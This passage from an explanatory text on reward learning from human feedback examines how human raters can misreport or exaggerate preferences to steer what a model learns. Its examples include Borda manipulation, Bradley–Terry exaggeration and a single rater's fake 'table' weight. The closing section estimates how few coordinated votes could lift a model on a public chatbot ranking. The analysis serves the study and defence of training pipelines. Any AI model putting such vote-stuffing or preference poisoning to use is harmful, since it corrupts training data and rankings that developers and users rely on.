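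Halpern and colleagues warn that tailoring answers to each person can also harm users themselves by narrowing the information they see and reinforcing what they already believe, and they note calls to limit personalisation. Kirk and others proposed one such limit in *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), letting individual preferences apply only within restrictions set by governments and the organisations that deploy the model. Those restrictions are the same for every user, so people who disagree about them still have to settle on one set.

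## Raters who misreport to shift the result

When a group must settle on one answer, each member has a reason to consider how the others will vote. A rater who cares about the outcome can sometimes get a result they prefer by giving a false judgment. Whether this works depends on the aggregation rule and on what raters can report.

### Ranking a strong rival last

In the five-rater example, three raters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. Borda count gives B 7 points, A 6 and C 2, so pooled training puts B first. Suppose two of the three A supporters misreport their ranking as A, C, B. B loses two of its wins over C and falls to 5 points, C rises to 4, and A wins with 6.

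One liar is enough to tie A and B at 6 points each. The liar gains more when the policy is trained harder against the scores. With a weak penalty for leaving the starting model (λ = 0.1), the policy's chance of giving A rises from under 5% to 50%. With a stronger penalty (λ = 1), it rises only from 38% to 41%, while the chance of C, the liar's least favorite, rises from 11% to 18%. The liar then benefits only if they place B less than about a third of the way from C to A in value.

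When raters on both sides misreport, the result can be worse for everyone. Suppose half the raters sincerely rank X first, then Y, then an evasive answer, then an off-topic one, and the other half rank Y first and X second. If everyone votes honestly, X and Y average 2.5 points each and the evasive answer gets 1. If every rater moves the other side's favorite to the bottom, X and Y fall to 1.5 each and the evasive answer wins with 2, although every rater prefers both X and Y to it. The votes are then the same as in the earlier example of a bland winner, where they were sincere, so a developer who sees only the votes cannot tell whether raters misreported.

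Voting theorists have long known that Borda count can give voters an incentive to misreport their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite a 1998 paper by the philosopher Michael Dummett and conclude that raters whose comparisons train a reward model have the same incentive, because training on pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count.

A different voting rule would not remove the incentive to misreport. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that accept any rankings from the voters, always pick a single winner, and can elect at least three different options. Under every such rule, either one voter always decides the winner or a voter can sometimes gain by lying. Developers can replace Borda count with the Copeland rule, which also needs only the vote shares, but the theorem applies to that too. With only two options, a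 majority vote is strategyproof, meaning nobody can ever gain by lying, because voting against the option you prefer can only hurt it.

### Exaggerating without limit

Raters can also misreport how strongly they feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues study raters whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, so a rater shows a strong preference by choosing the same way nearly every time. In the chatbot example, a majority user who prefers B by 1 unit picks it 73% of the time, 23 percentage points above chance. By always picking B, the same user would raise that difference to 50 points and more than double their influence on the model.

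They prove that this holds generally under the linear assumptions behind their random-rater result. A rater does better by reporting their true preferences multiplied by 2 than by reporting them honestly, and better still by multiplying by 3. No report is best, because a larger multiple always improves on it. But the gains shrink. A minority user who prefers A by 10 already picks it 99.995% of the time and has almost nothing left to gain.

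Exaggeration therefore helps people with mild preferences most. If all the chatbot's users exaggerate, the votes lose the little information about preference strength that noisy choices carried. B's share of the votes rises from 58.5% to 80% and its fitted lead from 0.34 to 1.39, the same as if every rater were perfectly consistent.

Explicit reports of preference strength have the same problem. In the earlier example, discarding weak answers gave A a 40–20 win. The 40 raters who weakly preferred B could restore B's 60–40 majority by ticking the next box up.

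Max-min training rewards a different exaggeration, because it serves whoever appears to be worst off. Suppose the two people who value X, Y and Z at 10, 6, 0 and at 0, 2, 3 report their values directly. If both are honest, the max-min policy gives Y 43% of the time and Z 57%, and each person gets an average value of 2.57. If person 2 instead exaggerates the gaps between Z and the other options fivefold, reporting −12, −2, 3, the policy gives Z 73% of the time. Person 2's true average rises to 2.73 and person 1's falls to 1.64.

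Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor a method by Zhong and others that adds up raters' estimated rewards is strategyproof. Under the second method, a single strategic rater can destroy nearly all the achievable welfare. Their construction uses a feature that nobody cares about. For example, suppose 99 raters value response S at 1 and T at 0, while the hundredth values T at 1 and S at 0. T also includes a table. If the hundredth rater answers every comparison as though a table were worth 100, the estimated rewards add up to 101 for T and 99 for S, and the policy gives T, which 99 of the 100 raters consider worthless. The lie takes many comparisons to work, because a short record of consistent choices cannot support an estimate of 100, and a penalty on large weights would limit it further.

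### When an honest vote is the best vote

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove a seemingly opposite result, that pooled training is strategyproof under the same linear assumptions if raters can report only which response they prefer and their labels are deterministic votes.

The five-rater example shows why this is compatible with the Borda manipulation. In that setting, each query offers only two of the three responses. As before, honest voting leads the model to pick A in 40% of queries, B in 47% and C in 13%. If one A supporter falsely votes for C over B, A stays at 40%, B falls to 40% and C rises to 20%. The false vote doesn't help A, and it replaces some B responses with C, which the rater likes less.

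When the policy must choose one of three responses, the same false vote lowers B's score enough for A to beat it. A vote on one pair can therefore affect the choice between a different pair. In the query model, a false vote also changes the fitted probability for A against B, but these side effects cancel over the whole mix of queries.

The query model also permits fewer preferences than the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which assumes that voters can rank the possible outcomes in any order. In the query model, an outcome is a list of answers, one for each query, and each person's welfare is the sum of what they get from each answer. A person who prefers answer A to answer B on one query therefore prefers it regardless of the answers to other queries, so many of the rankings that the theorem needs cannot occur.

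The honesty guarantee disappears once training sharpens the policy or lets it choose among many responses, as chatbots do.

### Voting query by query, and drawing a dictator

Wojtowicz and colleagues generalise the result to any rule under which the developer settles each query by a separate vote, an extra vote for a response never counts against it, and a unanimous choice always wins. A person's welfare is a sum over queries, and their vote on a query affects only that query, so they do best by voting honestly on each one.

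The rule may differ from query to query. For the Pell Grant query, a developer could keep the information in the answer unless 90% of raters object. If 80% object, the information stays, and nobody on either side can gain by lying. However, the developer must know in advance which queries need such a high threshold, because the votes no longer show how much anyone cares.

Every strategyproof rule in effect offers each person a menu that depends only on other people's reports, then gives them their favorite item from it. Under the 90% rule, a rater whose vote would decide the result has both answers on the menu, and every other rater has one. Explicitly listing all strategyproof rules is a long-standing open problem in economics, even for lotteries over a few options.

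A random dictatorship also belongs to the query-by-query family. The person drawn has no reason to lie, and the others have no influence. People still do best by reporting honestly even if they don't know their own chance of being drawn, provided that the developer fixes the chances before seeing any reports.

The cost is the unbounded worst-case loss of welfare described earlier, which Wojtowicz and colleagues prove no choice of probabilities can prevent. It arises when the rule misses a good compromise. Suppose two raters answer two questions. On the first, one rater gains 10 from "yes" and the other gains 8 from "no". On the second, the first rater gains 1 from "yes" and the other gains 3 from "no". The best policy says "yes" and then "no", for a total gain of 2 over tossing a coin for each answer. The first rater as dictator would say "yes" to both questions, and the second would say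 "no" to both. In either case, the total gain over tossing coins is zero.

The loss is smaller when people agree. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that it is at most a multiple of the average distance between each rater's preferences and the group's average. In their four datasets, the measured loss fell as the typical majority grew.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, the welfare from any strategyproof training method can be as low as 1/k of the best possible, however much data the developer collects. They treat training as an election and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one rater, the dictator, or always choose between the same two responses. Suppose that all 100 raters value response S at nearly 1, but the dictator values T slightly more and nobody else values T at all. The dictator's choice of T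 then gives an average value of 0.01. A rule restricted to two responses fails if both are worthless and a third is good.

Their raters have linear preferences, as do the raters in the query model. Linearity alone doesn't rule out any set of values, because every set is linear if each response has its own feature. The query model avoids the theorem because each query can be decided separately.

The two papers also measure the welfare lost under a random dictatorship from different starting points. If each rater's values start at 0 for the worst response, a random dictatorship among k equally weighted raters always achieves an expected total of at least 1/k of the best possible, since each rater has a 1/k chance of getting their favorite. The fraction can fall to zero only when welfare means the gain over a coin toss, as it does for Wojtowicz and colleagues.

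### Taking the median of the estimates

To get closer to the best average, Kleine Buening and colleagues accept a small incentive to lie. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has four steps:

1. For each rater, fit the feature weights that make that rater's choices most probable.
2. Put a confidence set around each estimate, containing the weights that the data do not rule out.
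3. Take the median weight across raters, feature by feature, for every combination of weights from these sets.
4. Choose the policy whose welfare is highest under the least favorable of these medians.

The median stops a rater from gaining influence by exaggerating. In the table example, 99 raters give tables a weight of 0 and one exaggerates and reports 100. The average weight is 1, but the median is 0, and it would still be 0 if that rater reported a million.

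The method assumes that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. With exact estimates, the best policy then pushes each feature as far as possible in the direction of its median weight. As in the query model, the problem splits into separate yes-or-no questions, each decided by majority vote. But features of real text often depend on each other. An answer can't be both very short and very detailed, for example, so a false report about length could affect how much detail people get.

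Exact estimates would need unlimited data. With n comparisons from each rater and d features, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound requires each rater's comparisons to cover every policy the developer might choose, while ordinary guarantees for RLHF only need data about the best policy.

Up to constants and logarithms, the policy's shortfall from the best average welfare is at most

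√(d/k) + κ × k × √(d/n),

where κ is larger when the raters' data cover the best policy poorly. More raters shrink the first term but enlarge the second, unless each of them also answers more questions. With κ = 1, the two terms are equal when n = k³, which is 1,000 comparisons each for 10 raters and a billion each for 1,000 raters. This is an upper limit, so the method may do much better in practice, but it suits small panels more than large crowds.

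The first term can go to zero only if the median and the average of the weights favor the same policy. In the chatbot example, the median favors B and the average favors A, so the method would choose B no matter how many raters there were. A rule that prevents a small group from changing the result by overstating its needs will also fail to account for real needs.

### Charging for influence

Payments can discourage exaggeration while still letting strength of preference count. Park and colleagues design such a scheme for raters who report probabilities instead of picking one answer. In their model, a rater's utility falls with the distance between the rater's opinion and the pooled one, and with any cost the developer imposes. They show that their pooling rule maximises the total of these utilities, and their mechanism sets the costs so that raters do best by reporting their true opinions.

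Kleine Buening and colleagues note that proposals of this kind often extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory, which charges each person for the loss their report causes everyone else. Suppose four raters would each pay 1 for response B and a fifth would pay 10 for A. The reported total favors A by 10 to 4. Without the fifth rater, the others would have got B, so the fifth pays 4, the total value they lose, and still has a net gain of 6.

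If one of the four claims that B is worth 8, B wins by 11 to 10. Without that rater, A would have won, and the other four raters would have been better off by 10 − 3 = 7. The rater who lied therefore pays 7 for a result worth 1 to them.

Money is the common unit here, so a low-income student might badly need to hear about the Pell Grant and still be unable to outbid families who would rather not hear about it. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that payments are often impractical in real applications. Users who rate a chatbot's answers for free are unlikely to agree to pay for holding an unusual opinion.

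### Lying and carelessness

These incentive results come from proofs and constructed cases, so they do not measure how often raters lie. As illustrations, Kleine Buening and colleagues imagine labelers who misreport to reinforce narratives they favor, and Park and colleagues point out that users of online rating systems may give extreme scores to pull the overall rating toward their own view.

The motive to misreport probably varies a lot between settings. Contractors have less at stake than users, and the Borda manipulation requires them to guess how others will vote. The thumbs ratings that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic in 2025 are not evidence of misreporting, since users may have sincerely liked being flattered.

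Public chatbot rankings, where visitors vote between two models' answers, give a clearer motive to misreport because developers benefit when their model ranks higher. Suppose a model has won half of 10,000 votes, and a group that can recognise its style adds 300 votes for it. Its share rises to 51.5%, worth about 10 points on a chess-style rating scale, which could be enough to overtake a close rival. This calculation shows how few votes an attack could need, but it isn't evidence of how often anyone attempts one.

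Raters who coordinate their answers can move the result in a chosen direction, whereas careless raters mostly shrink the gaps between scores, unless one side is more careless than the other. If 55% of raters prefer B, and a random tenth of all raters start answering by coin toss, B's share falls to 54.5% and B still wins. If that tenth instead always votes for A, B's share falls to 49.5% and A wins.

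Checks designed to catch carelessness can help raters who lie. A rater who always picks A passes any test that repeats the question, and gains influence when honest raters who waver are dropped. Screening raters for agreement with the researchers won't stop someone who answers honestly except on one political topic.

Some researchers limit the damage from an adversary who corrupts a fixed fraction of the labels, whatever the motive. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead define a strategic rater as one who answers according to a false set of preferences, to separate strategy from noise. Such a rater's labels look exactly like those of an honest person who holds those preferences, so no statistical test on one rater's labels can detect the misreporting. A developer would need other evidence, such as groups of accounts that start voting the same way on the same day, and even that could come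 from people who sincerely agree.
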